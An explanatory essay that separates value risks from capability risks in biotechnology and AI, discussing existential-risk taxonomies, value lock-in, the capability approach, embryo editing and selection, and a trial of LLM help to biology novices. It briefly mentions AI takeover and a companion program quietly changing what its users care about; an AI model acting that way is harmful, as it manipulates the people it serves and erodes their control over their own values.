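# Value risks and capability risks from biotechnology and advanced AI

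## What is the difference between a value risk and a capability risk?

Biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in two broad ways. They can kill people, disable them or take away their power over their own affairs. They can also make people's lives emptier or turn their efforts to worse ends, while leaving them alive, healthy and able. Most writing on the dangers of new technology deals with the first kind of harm. The second is a more common concern in writing on human genetics, especially on heritable genome editing (changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person can pass the change on) and embryo selection (choosing which IVF embryo to implant based on its DNA). It also comes up in discussions of AI.

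Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a capability risk, a laboratory builds a virus that spreads like influenza and kills half of the people who catch it. In the second, a value risk, parents everywhere give their children a genetic change that has passed every safety test. The children grow up healthy, clever and content, and they work, vote and raise families, but they cannot love anyone. Many people would think that something terrible had happened to them, even though no doctor would find them ill and they would say their lives were going well.

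The virus poses a **capability risk**: a risk that people die, become disabled, or lose the power to act and to steer their future. The genetic change poses a **value risk**: a risk that life becomes less good or less meaningful, or that worse values come to guide it, even if people survive and can do as much as before. (Whether people who cannot love really "can do as much as before" is a fair question, and the main objection to the distinction starts from it.)

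Value risks and capability risks both concern outcomes, but some objections to gene editing do not. *Genome editing*, a review by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, treats "welfare and risk" as only one moral perspective on the technology, alongside appeals to human rights and a conservative scepticism about deliberate intervention in complex biological processes. Someone can believe that editing an embryo violates a right without predicting that it will make anybody's life worse. Their belief is about wrongdoing, and it can be true or false whatever the risks are.

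### Goodness, meaning and values

A value risk can threaten how good or meaningful people's lives are, or the values that guide them. These losses often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

A heritable edit could reduce the goodness of its carriers' lives. For example, it might protect them against a common infection but also give them a slight, constant unease. They would hold the same jobs, love the same people and support the same causes as they would without the edit, and their lives would have as much point, but every day would feel a little worse.

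For meaning, imagine that machines take over medical research and do it far better than people can. A former researcher lives long and comfortably, enjoys most of her days and still thinks that curing disease is among the most worthwhile things anyone can do. She could run every experiment that she ran before. Nobody needs the results. (Some writers call this sort of danger "ikigai risk", from the Japanese word for a reason for living.)

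People's values can change while their lives remain pleasant and feel meaningful. Suppose that parents could select embryos for loyalty to their own group, and that after some generations the result was a cheerful, close-knit people, full of purpose but indifferent to what happens to outsiders. Their values would have changed for the worse. A change of values is a risk only if the new values are worse, and judging that requires a standard of comparison, which is hard to establish.

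The difference between the three affects how easily such a loss can be detected. A happiness survey would pick up the uneasy carriers but probably miss the researcher, and the loyal people's results would look like a success.

### Ford's "value risk" and the older "quality risk"

"Value risk" and "capability risk" are not an established pair of terms, and other writers may use either one differently. Adam Ford, who writes and conducts interviews about the future of technology, uses "value risk" for the entrenchment of bad or suboptimal values, and thinks he first heard the phrase from the futures researcher Anders Sandberg. Ford's sense is narrower than the one here. It excludes the uneasy carriers and the idle researcher, because their values are fine, and it also excludes a turn to worse values that people abandon after a generation.

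An older, related term is "quality risk". It appears in *Some considerations for different ways to reduce x-risk*, a post from about 2016 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. The post divides the dangers to humanity's long-term future into "population risks", which could annihilate intelligent life from Earth, and quality risks, which could lead to "a very large civilization that’s not very good". It leaves readers to decide what counts as good. Its main example is a civilisation whose moral circle is too narrow, so that it ignores the interests of beings who are unlike its rulers or lack power, as people now largely ignore the interests of farmed animals.

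Quality risk is close to value risk, with two differences. It applies only to very large civilisations, so it could not describe a harm to one country or one generation. It also includes futures in which people have lost their freedom. The post mentions an authoritarian government as one way the quality of life might get "stuck", but a government that strips people of the power to steer their future is primarily a capability risk, even if it also does other harm.

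### Which existential catastrophes are value risks?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. It defines the classes in terms of "technological maturity", roughly the point at which humanity's control over nature and economic productivity are about as high as is feasible.

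| Bostrom's class | What happens | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Capability |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Usually capability |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair | Usually value |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good | Either |

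In Bostrom's scheme, flawed realisation is the closest to a value risk, almost by definition, because humanity's powers are near their peak at technological maturity and whatever is missing must be something other than power. (When a commenter asked how quality risk related to the scheme, the reply was that it covered both flawed realisation and subsequent ruination.) The match is imperfect because a civilisation can be powerful when most people in it are not. For example, a mature civilisation under an immovable tyrant has every technology, but almost nobody is free to use it.

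Stagnation is also awkward because whether it counts as a loss depends on the benchmark, which critics have attacked. If people everywhere chose a comfortable life and never developed much further, Bostrom's definition would make that an existential catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* traces the founding ideas of the field to a "techno-utopian approach", on which the best future is a maximally technological one with enormous quantities of utilitarian value. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, likewise argues that existential risk research takes technological possibilities as its measure of what the future could be. A person who rejects that measure can still worry about value risks, but will draw up a different list of them.

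In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives a simpler division into three possible outcomes: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form. Extinction and collapse are capability risks, but dystopias need further sorting. Ord's subdivision, as described in the EA Forum's *Dystopia* entry, largely sorts them by how many of the inhabitants want the world they live in.

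In an enforced dystopia, some people want the bad world and the rest cannot resist; Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard example. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants it. The entry borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which every person must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the arrangement, but no one can escape it by acting alone. In both worlds, life is wretched and people have lost the power to change their society's direction, so both belong with capability risks even though no one's body or mind has changed. A desired dystopia is the only one of the three that most people want and keep going themselves, so it is a value risk without also being a capability risk.

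The entry illustrates a desired dystopia with Bostrom's example, in which people hand over more and more to digital minds until nothing conscious remains, though the machines claim to be flourishing. This scenario fits the label poorly because no one is left to have a worse life, so it looks like extinction. A better example would be people who remain conscious and free but are attached to something worthless.

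Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity’s longterm potential". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) asks what "potential" could mean, and the answer determines how many value risks the definition covers. If potential is the value of the best future that remains possible, almost nothing destroys it. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship, propped up by advanced technology, with about a 1% chance of ever falling. The best future is still possible, so potential has hardly changed, yet nearly all reasonable hope has gone. Alternatively, potential might be the value to expect if humanity takes the best course open to it. Greaves rejects this too, because many events are catastrophes precisely because humanity will not take the best course afterwards. This is especially true of changes of value. People who have come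 to care about worse things could still take the best course but won't, so this definition would not count the change as a loss of potential.

Greaves therefore prefers to define existential catastrophe by expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

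where E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C(V) is its expected value if C were to happen, and E_X(V) its expected value if humanity died out at once and without pain. The fraction α is large; Greaves would accept 90%, or 50%. Set E(V) at 100, extinction at 0 and α at 50%. A heritable change that spread to everyone and cut the expected value of the future to 30 would then be an existential catastrophe, at a loss of 70, although it killed no one. A change that cut it to 90 would be a value loss and nothing like an existential one. And a future with more misery than happiness could score below zero, which makes it worse than extinction.

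The formula's moral judgements depend entirely on V, which it leaves undefined. If everyone lived for ever as well as the luckiest people in today's richest countries, few people other than classical utilitarians would call the outcome a disaster. But according to the EA Forum entry, it might count as a dystopia on classical utilitarianism, because a world built to maximise good experience would contain so much more value.

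Greaves also does not mention the human species in her definition. It need not be a catastrophe if genetically enhanced descendants replaced *Homo sapiens*, provided they kept the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter so much. She lists human enhancement (an intervention meant to raise a trait above what health requires) among possible "existential eucatastrophes", events as good as existential catastrophes are bad. So on this view, that editing might one day produce people who are no longer quite *Homo sapiens* does not by itself count against it, because what matters is what those people's lives would contain.

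### Value drift and value lock-in

Values can go wrong by changing or by becoming fixed. **Value drift** is a gradual change in what people or AI systems care about, which can happen without anyone choosing it. **Value lock-in** is a state in which one set of values has become very hard or impossible to revise. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* lists drift as a separate bad outcome. In its "decay" scenarios, AI makes civilisation more fragile, for instance by spreading misinformation until people no longer share a picture of the truth, and this may end in "destructive value drift" without direct extinction or an AI takeover. Value drift is not always a risk, because a society can also drift towards kindness.

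It is hard to guard against both value drift and lock-in, because a perfect defence against drift would be a lock-in. According to a commenter on *Some considerations for different ways to reduce x-risk*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano worries that values spread by campaigning will tend to drift afterwards anyway, and he does not want to lock in his present values because they could be wrong. Another commenter sees a similar conflict between avoiding lock-in and physical safety, since a single world power with strong surveillance would probably make extinction less likely but might also lock in mediocre values that a more varied society would have improved on.

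Lock-in can be either a capability risk or a value risk. Greaves describes a dictatorship that AI technology has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this and everyone else still hopes for a successful revolt. The people under it have lost the power to change their society's direction, so they have suffered a capability loss. But a population might also be free to revise its values at any time and never see a reason to. This lock-in through contentment is a value risk if the values are poor. Greaves uses the dictatorship to argue that the catastrophe happens when the regime takes over, not when people later discover that it is permanent. With value drift, there may be no identifiable year in which the loss occurred.

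A lock-in also doesn't have to be total to be worth preventing. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against the view that nearly every possible future is either close to worthless or close to the best. They count locking in values, institutions and distributions of power among the ways to shape the long-term future besides affecting existential risk. If they are right, many value risks are too mild to be existential but still matter for a very long time.

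### The objection from the capability approach

The distinction between value risks and capability risks looks doubtful under one respected theory of well-being, the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen founded and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. This theory judges how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and to be. A "capability" is a real opportunity, and a "functioning" is an opportunity that someone has taken up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates the word "real" with a voter who has every legal right to vote but lacks the capability because she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport.

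Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others and control over one's surroundings. The fifth, emotions, includes being able to love others, grieve for them and be angry when anger is justified, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*. The contented children in the opening case have therefore lost a central capability. According to the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, Nussbaum holds that every government should guarantee its citizens a minimum of all ten. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) quotes her view that removing such central freedoms makes a life "not worthy of human dignity". If a good life largely consists in capabilities, then losing them is already a loss of value, and the supposed value risk is a capability risk.

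Much of this objection is correct. Capability losses are bad because they are nearly always losses of value as well, and the definitions allow a harm to be both. The objection is also right about the opening case, which involves both kinds of loss, since people who cannot love have lost an ability in the ordinary sense of the word. But it does not follow that every loss of value is a loss of capability, because in some cases value falls while abilities stay the same.

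In a variant of the genetic case, the children can love but hardly ever want to. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, someone has a real freedom to do something if she has all the means to do it *should she wish to*, so the children would still have the freedom to love. Nussbaum's approach allows for large differences in what people do with their opportunities. Two people with the same capability for play may use it quite differently, one by swimming and the other by volunteering at a homeless shelter, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she does not intend to offer a comprehensive doctrine of human flourishing. That restraint is a virtue when deciding what governments owe to citizens with different ways of life, but it also means that a population could have all ten capabilities, leave love and friendship almost entirely unused, and have lost nothing on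 her list.

A defender of Nussbaum could reasonably reply that a gene that fixed people's wishes in advance might damage their practical reason, which is the ability to form a conception of the good and to reflect on it critically. Nussbaum calls all ten capabilities equally important but puts special emphasis on practical reason and affiliation. If the gene does damage practical reason, the objection succeeds again. But suppose that these people can and do reflect, and find nothing lacking. Some readers will say that their lives are fine, and others that their lives are diminished. These readers agree about every ability the people have but still disagree about value, so value and ability cannot be the same thing.

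The people bred for attachment to their own group also show the difference, since they are fully able to care about outsiders but do not. Capability can even rise while value falls. Ratti and Graves give the example of the capability to become a hitman, which expands what a person can do but works against human flourishing. Theorists of the capability approach disagree about whether to call this a capability at all. If the word covers only valuable opportunities, then losing a capability is a loss of value by definition, and the objection is true only because of that definition. If the word is neutral and includes the ability to kill, as some theorists prefer, then counting capabilities is not enough to determine whether life has got better.

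Technology can also cause a subtler problem by changing what people take a capability to be. Ratti and Graves mention social media, which have shaped how people think about personal relationships and so what they understand by "affiliation". A society might continue to judge that its members have this capability even as their friendships weakened.

The capability approach offers one useful argument to anyone who takes value risks seriously. Sen developed it partly because he distrusted reports of satisfaction, since people living in deprivation often lower their expectations to cope. If contentment is weak evidence that a poor person's life is going well, the same is true for people who are content because of their genes.

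AI developers and regulators use the word "capability" in another sense. By "dangerous capabilities", they mean things that an AI system can do, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, whereas a capability risk concerns abilities that people lose. Dangerous capabilities often lead to capability risks. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would confer, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. People who misuse that power could kill or subjugate others. But a companion program with no dangerous capabilities might still change what its users care about, and a test for cyberattack or weapons capabilities would not detect that change.

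## What can biotechnology do to people now, and what might it do later?

The children who cannot love and the people bred for loyalty to their own group are hypothetical, and whether anyone could produce them depends on what laboratories can do with human DNA. Doctors can now edit some of a living patient's cells, researchers can edit an embryo in a dish, and companies can help parents choose among embryos. These methods differ in what the next generation inherits.

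| Method | What happens to the DNA | What descendants inherit | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a patient's own cells | An editor changes it in some tissues | Normally nothing | In use for a few diseases |
| Editing an embryo | An editor changes it, ideally in every cell | The edit, and any mistakes | Laboratory research, apart from a rogue experiment in 2018 |
| Selecting among embryos | Nothing | The usual mixture of the parents' DNA | On sale |

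### Treating a patient's own cells

Most gene editing so far has involved somatic cells, which are all body cells except eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them. The best-known tool is CRISPR-Cas9, in which a strand of RNA guides a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. In 2023 Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease, became the first CRISPR therapy approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* (Undark, 2026, republished by Truthdig).

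Doctors have since made a treatment for a single patient, a boy born in 2024 with a rare metabolic disorder that could have killed him. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia gave him a therapy that changed one letter of the DNA in his liver cells. It used a base editor, a newer tool that makes such changes without cutting both strands. The New York Times (2026) describes him as cured. But because the therapy went to his liver, any children he has could still inherit the faulty letter from him.

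These treatments are expensive and sometimes dangerous. Truthdig reports that gene therapies usually cost millions of dollars per patient, and that a 27-year-old man with muscular dystrophy died in 2022 from an immune reaction to the virus that delivered his CRISPR therapy. Companies are trying to simplify delivery. The Blaze's *Get ready for 'Prime Editing'* (2026), which relays Prime Medicine's own account, describes the company's trials of a single injection to correct the mutations that cause Wilson disease, a disorder in which copper builds up in the liver and brain.

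Editing somatic cells raises few value risks beyond those of ordinary medicine. An adult patient can accept or refuse the treatment, and its effects are not normally passed on to the patient's children.

### Editing an embryo

Embryo editing starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic collects perhaps 10 to 20 eggs and fertilises the mature ones. After five or six days, a few may reach the blastocyst stage, when the clinic can implant one. If a scientist injects a gene editor into the egg along with the sperm, or into the fertilised egg a day later, every later cell should carry the change, including those that will make the child's eggs or sperm, so the edit is heritable.

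In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two babies, Lulu and Nana, whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR to try to make them immune to HIV. According to *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025), he worked outside national regulations and breached basic principles of research ethics, including informed consent. He spent three years in prison.

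CRISPR is badly suited to embryos because it cuts both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos often repair the break badly. In earlier experiments, up to half of the cells in edited embryos had lost or gained all or part of a chromosome. Base editors nick only one strand. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, describes tests of base editors on PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and on a pair of genes for the fetal form of haemoglobin. It reports that the chromosomes carrying the target genes were intact in all 117 cells examined from base-edited embryos.

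Two kinds of error remain. An **off-target edit** is a change at an unintended place in the genome, usually where the DNA resembles the target. **Mosaicism** means that only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit, or that different cells carry different edits. It arises easily because a fertilised egg has copied its chromosomes by the day after fertilisation, and the editor then has to change four copies of the target gene. If it misses one, the cells that inherit that copy will differ from the rest. Jerabek and colleagues found mosaicism at PCSK9 in seven of the nine embryos they could check for it. A clinic can remove and test only a few cells from an embryo it plans to implant, so it cannot be sure what the others contain.

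The experiments also revealed a hazard no one had predicted. None of the 19 embryos that the team injected with RNA instructions for the editor developed past the first few divisions, whereas 8 of the 25 injected with the finished protein reached the later stages.

The version *Nature* published in September was less reassuring than the preprint. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that some experiments produced the edit in every cell. It also reports that large chromosomal deletions did occur, though much less often than with CRISPR, and that the editor altered additional sites as the embryos grew. Dieter Egli, who led the study, said it was "currently not possible" to use the method safely in patients. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* had already objected that releasing the preprint before peer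 review, to wide press coverage, made the technology look safer than the evidence warranted, and the deletions suggest that this objection was fair.

Even if embryo editing were safe, few patients would need it. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have their IVF embryos tested and implant a healthy one. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*, says that editing would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of people. The strongest medical case is a couple who both have two copies of a harmful variant, since all of their embryos would inherit the disease. Other couples get too few unaffected embryos. Ian Watts, who carries a variant that causes a degenerative nerve disease, and his partner got eight embryos with normal chromosomes from three rounds of IVF. Only three were free of the variant, and the couple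 hoped for three or four children. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) give lack of medical need as their first reason for keeping the technique out of use for at least ten years, ahead of safety and unsettled ethical questions.

### The companies

Several American start-ups, including Bootstrap Bio and San Francisco-based Preventive, are pursuing embryo editing, although using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy is illegal in the United States. Preventive's co-founder Lucas Harrington estimated in 2024, before he started the company, that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Bootstrap Bio has also considered developing the technique for use in pregnancies.

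Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed "co-founder conflict" in a post on X, then started Origin Genomics in New York. The new company's launch statement describes it as "solely focused on research". In late September, NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* described that research. Couples with inherited diseases donate affected embryos, and Origin's scientists take stem cells from the embryos to test which gene editors can correct the fault. The company is also testing editors it designed with the help of AI. Tie hopes the data will persuade Congress to let the FDA consider trials.

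Tie rules out editing for intelligence or other enhancement. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that the field's companies are being honest about their aims, and told NPR that they are "really in the business of embryo — and thus ultimately baby — improvement". Both claims are hard to check while the work is limited to correcting single mutations. But some of the people around these companies openly want enhancement. Truthdig reported clear interest in engineering smarter and stronger people, as well as in preventing disease, at a 2025 Berkeley meeting of investors, scientists and entrepreneurs in reproductive genetics.

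### Selecting among embryos

Parents who want a more intelligent child can already pay for embryo testing, which involves no gene editing. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* describes Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that scores embryos for height, body mass index and intelligence as well as for disease. One woman paid the company about $10,000.

The company uses polygenic scores. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up many small genetic effects, most of them far too weak to matter alone. How much parents can gain by choosing the embryo with the highest score depends on how many embryos they have and how good the score is:

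expected gain = i(n) × SD × √(R²/2)

SD is the standard deviation of the trait in the population, which is 15 points for IQ. R² is the share of the differences between people that the score predicts. The formula divides by two because the embryos are siblings, who vary genetically about half as much as unrelated people do. i(n) is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of n random draws from a bell curve will be, on average. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

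Suppose a couple has ten embryos and the score has an R² of 0.10. Half of 0.10 is 0.05, and the square root of 0.05 is about 0.224. The embryos' predicted IQs therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × 0.224, or about 3.4 points. The highest-scoring embryo should be 1.54 standard deviations above the average of the ten, or about 5 IQ points.

Published estimates of the gain differ widely, but most of the difference comes from R².

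| R² | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Whose estimate it roughly matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 | Karavani and colleagues (2019) |
| 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 | The worked example |
| 0.19 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 | Nucleus (2026) |
| 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | Shulman and Bostrom (2014) |

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated what embryo selection might eventually achieve by assuming much better genetic prediction than anyone had in 2014. On that assumption, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points. They also considered repeating the selection over several generations in the laboratory by turning embryonic stem cells into new eggs and sperm, which could add far more. However, no clinic can yet make usable human eggs and sperm this way, and nobody can predict IQ from genes that accurately.

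Karavani and colleagues (*Cell*, 2019) estimated the IQ gain from embryo selection using the genetic scores available at the time. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) gives their result as about 2.5 points when choosing among five embryos and 3 among ten. Such estimates go out of date quickly because scores improve as geneticists study more people. In September 2026, Nucleus announced a new score and claimed that it could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". That figure is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The company's white paper puts the average gain over a randomly chosen embryo at about 7 points.

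Nucleus says that its score accounts for about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability between siblings. The formula gives the same 7 points if R² is 0.19, so the company's arithmetic is correct. The 19% itself is doubtful, however. Nucleus reached it after adjusting for the unreliability of the test, a short set of verbal and numerical questions. The company tested the score on siblings of European ancestry, and it may be less accurate for other families. A week before the launch, an American advertising watchdog told Nucleus to stop implying that it could pick out the smartest embryo. That is a stronger claim than an average gain of 7 points, because choosing embryos by score can raise the average across many families even if it often misses the smartest embryo in a given family. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine considers all such screening unproven and advises clinics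 not to use it.

The formula also leaves out some practical difficulties. It assumes the chosen embryo becomes a child, but many embryos fail after implantation, and parents must then use the next best one. A score built by comparing unrelated people can also reflect differences in upbringing, which don't help parents choose between sibling embryos.

Better scores will not remove the limits of selection. Nucleus says it has captured about 62% of the common genetic variation in cognitive ability. If that figure and the 19% are both right, a perfect score of the same kind would have an R² of about 0.31, and the best of ten embryos would gain about 9 points. Each additional embryo adds less than the one before. At an R² of 0.10, going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about 3 points, and a gain of 15 points would take more than 100,000 embryos. Even at the accuracy Nucleus claims, a 15-point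 gain would take about 1,000. Visscher and colleagues likewise estimate that changing a trait by one standard deviation would take tens of thousands of embryos per couple, which they call infeasible.

### Editing many genes at once

Larger changes would require editing many variants in the same embryo. Visscher and colleagues modelled this for several common diseases. They took the variants that large genetic studies had linked to each disease, assumed those variants caused it, and calculated the lifetime risk for someone edited as an embryo to carry the protective version of each variant.

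Ten edits reduced the risk of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%, and of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%. The risk of Alzheimer's disease fell from 5% to under 0.6%. The risk of depression fell less, from 15% to 9%. The effects on some bodily measurements were even larger. Five edits lowered LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations, far outside the normal range. The effect is this large because protective variants for cholesterol are rare, so nearly everyone has the harmful version and could benefit from editing.

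The model describes a technology that does not exist, as its creators acknowledge. They think that editing tens or hundreds of causal variants might become technically possible in about 30 years. Geneticists know very few of the causal variants for common diseases with certainty. They know stretches of DNA that tend to accompany a disease, but the real cause may be a neighbouring variant. If the two top-ranked variants for coronary artery disease turned out not to cause it, the ten edits would cut the risk about tenfold instead of 32-fold. A variant can also affect several traits, so removing one danger might add another. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply in *Nature*, objected that the risks were considerable and the benefits uncertain.

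The Columbia experiments suggest that the technology is still far off. With the protein editor, 61% of the cells the team examined had the intended change in both copies of the target gene. If ten separate edits each succeeded independently at that rate, fewer than 1% of cells would have all ten. Editors will improve, and researchers have already engineered versions of CRISPR that make dozens of edits at once, but every cell in an embryo would need to be edited correctly.

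Large changes in a few people would have little effect on the population average. If 1% of people had the five-standard-deviation drop in cholesterol, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. IVF accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023. If every one of those families had chosen an embryo with a 7-point IQ advantage, the average IQ of that year's babies would have risen by about 0.2 points.

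### Failed edits and engineered pathogens

The main capability risk of editing is a failed edit, which could kill an embryo or leave a child with a disease, and the child might pass the fault on. Visscher and colleagues also modelled off-target damage and found that it would substantially reduce the health and fertility of edited people if errors were common and each did appreciable harm. This would be terrible for the families, but the fault would spread only from parent to child, over decades, and doctors would have time to notice it. It could endanger a whole society only if a large part of that society used the same faulty edit before anyone found the fault.

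Engineered pathogens are a much greater capability risk than failed edits because a pathogen can spread to strangers within days. The concern is that someone could use modern biology to make a virus or bacterium more dangerous than those found in nature, or to recreate one that has disappeared. The skill required has been one barrier, since much laboratory work depends on knowledge that people gain by practice and that written instructions convey poorly. An important question is therefore whether AI systems can make up for a lack of practice.

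The largest public trial so far found little evidence that large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, could help novices with the laboratory work of making a virus, at least in 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and large language models. Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, though with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

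The difference is only one person, four against five, so AI could still have a real effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other measurements favoured AI. People who had it succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance) and got further through most of the individual steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold improvement.

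The models also date from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Participants were beginners who often struggled to get accurate DNA sequences from the AI, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The trial is good evidence that models that scored high on biology tests did not turn novices into competent virologists that summer. It cannot show how much current systems would help a novice, or how much any system would help a trained biologist, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

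### Which changes of character are out of reach?

Embryo selection can shift a trait only within the range that two parents' DNA allows, and only if someone has built a genetic score for it. Building a score requires measuring the trait in many people; Nucleus trained its intelligence score on data from about 500,000. A company could probably build similar scores for anxiety or sociability from questionnaires. If such a score had an R² of 0.02, choosing the best of ten embryos would move the trait by about 0.15 standard deviations, too little for most parents to notice. It is not even clear what to measure for the capacity to love or for indifference to outsiders.

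Removing the capacity to love altogether, or reliably instilling loyalty, would require gene editing and an understanding of the brain that no one has. Even large increases in intelligence would require multi-gene editing, which is decades away if it ever works. Still, Visscher and colleagues warn that future populations with radically different bodies and minds "may develop very different values from those living today". This is a value risk, though they don't use the term.

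The protective edit that leaves its carriers uneasy is the invented case closest to present methods. It could happen without any knowledge of the genetics of character, through a single edit with an unforeseen side effect on mood. He Jiankui's experiment also aimed to protect against an infection, and no test on an embryo could have shown how the children would feel.

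## Would changing human nature make human life worse?

Many critics of heritable genome editing think that human nature itself deserves protection, and that changing it enough would make life worse even if every edit did what the parents wanted. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002) gave this objection its best-known form in *Our Posthuman Future*. His main fear, quoted in a First Things review also titled *Our Posthuman Future*, is that biotechnology "will alter human nature" and so begin a "posthuman" stage of history.

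The objection usually combines three separate claims: that people have equal rights because they share a nature, that human nature determines what is good for people, and that human nature is a finely balanced whole that intervention would upset. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

### Do equal rights depend on a shared nature?

In a 2002 talk on his book, Fukuyama recalled Thomas Jefferson's remark that nature had not made some people with saddles on their backs and others "booted and spurred" to ride them. He argued that the principle of equality rests on the observation that people around the world are much alike. White men with property once denied political rights to women and African Americans because they believed these groups lacked the necessary intelligence or emotional character. Rights spread as people found that belief to be false. Fukuyama worries that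 enhancement could make such a belief true. If the rich were the first to buy genetic improvements, they would pass on their social advantages through their children's DNA.

Fukuyama calls what all humans share "Factor X". Tobey, in *What's Really Wrong with Genetic Enhancement*, a law journal article, examines the idea closely. Factor X is the essential quality that remains when one ignores everything accidental about a person, such as looks, class or talent. Fukuyama does not identify it with reason, language, moral choice or emotion alone. He thinks it consists of all of these combined in a human whole, which every member of the species has the genes to become. His argument is roughly this:

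1. All human beings have equal rights because they, and no other creatures, have Factor X.
2. Factor X depends on a genetic endowment that human beings share.
3. Enhancement could change that endowment in some people and not in others.
4. So enhancement could destroy the basis of equal rights.

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, health law specialists Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argue that membership in the human species is central to the meaning and enforcement of human rights. In their view, cloning and heritable genetic changes threaten that foundation because both could alter "the essence of humanity itself".

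Tobey also wants to prohibit enhancement, but he thinks Fukuyama's argument for doing so fails. The argument is circular, because Fukuyama sets out to find what is special about humans and concludes that it is the whole human being. Fukuyama is also inconsistent about whose characteristics matter. He ties rights to individual abilities when he says that a person with Alzheimer's disease has lost the part of their dignity that would let them vote, but to what is typical of a group when he bases universal equality on traits that "virtually all" humans share. On the first view, some humans already fall short, and on the second, Fukuyama needs a reason for choosing humans as the group instead of, say, mammals.

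Biology doesn't provide a human essence either. In *On Human Nature* (1986), the philosopher of biology David Hull denied that species have essences, meaning properties that all and only their members must have. Species vary and evolve, so even if every human and no other animal shared some trait today, that would be an accident and might not last. Hull also saw no reason why people must be essentially the same to have rights. He held that a species is a lineage whose members belong to it by descent, which implies that a genetically edited child of human parents is as human as anyone else.

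The philosopher Edouard Machery accepts much of this but keeps a less demanding notion of human nature. In *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008), he defines it as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Walking on two legs qualifies, even though some people never walk. Under this definition, it makes sense to say that technology might change human nature. But the definition cannot support Factor X, because some rights-holders may lack a trait that humans only tend to have.

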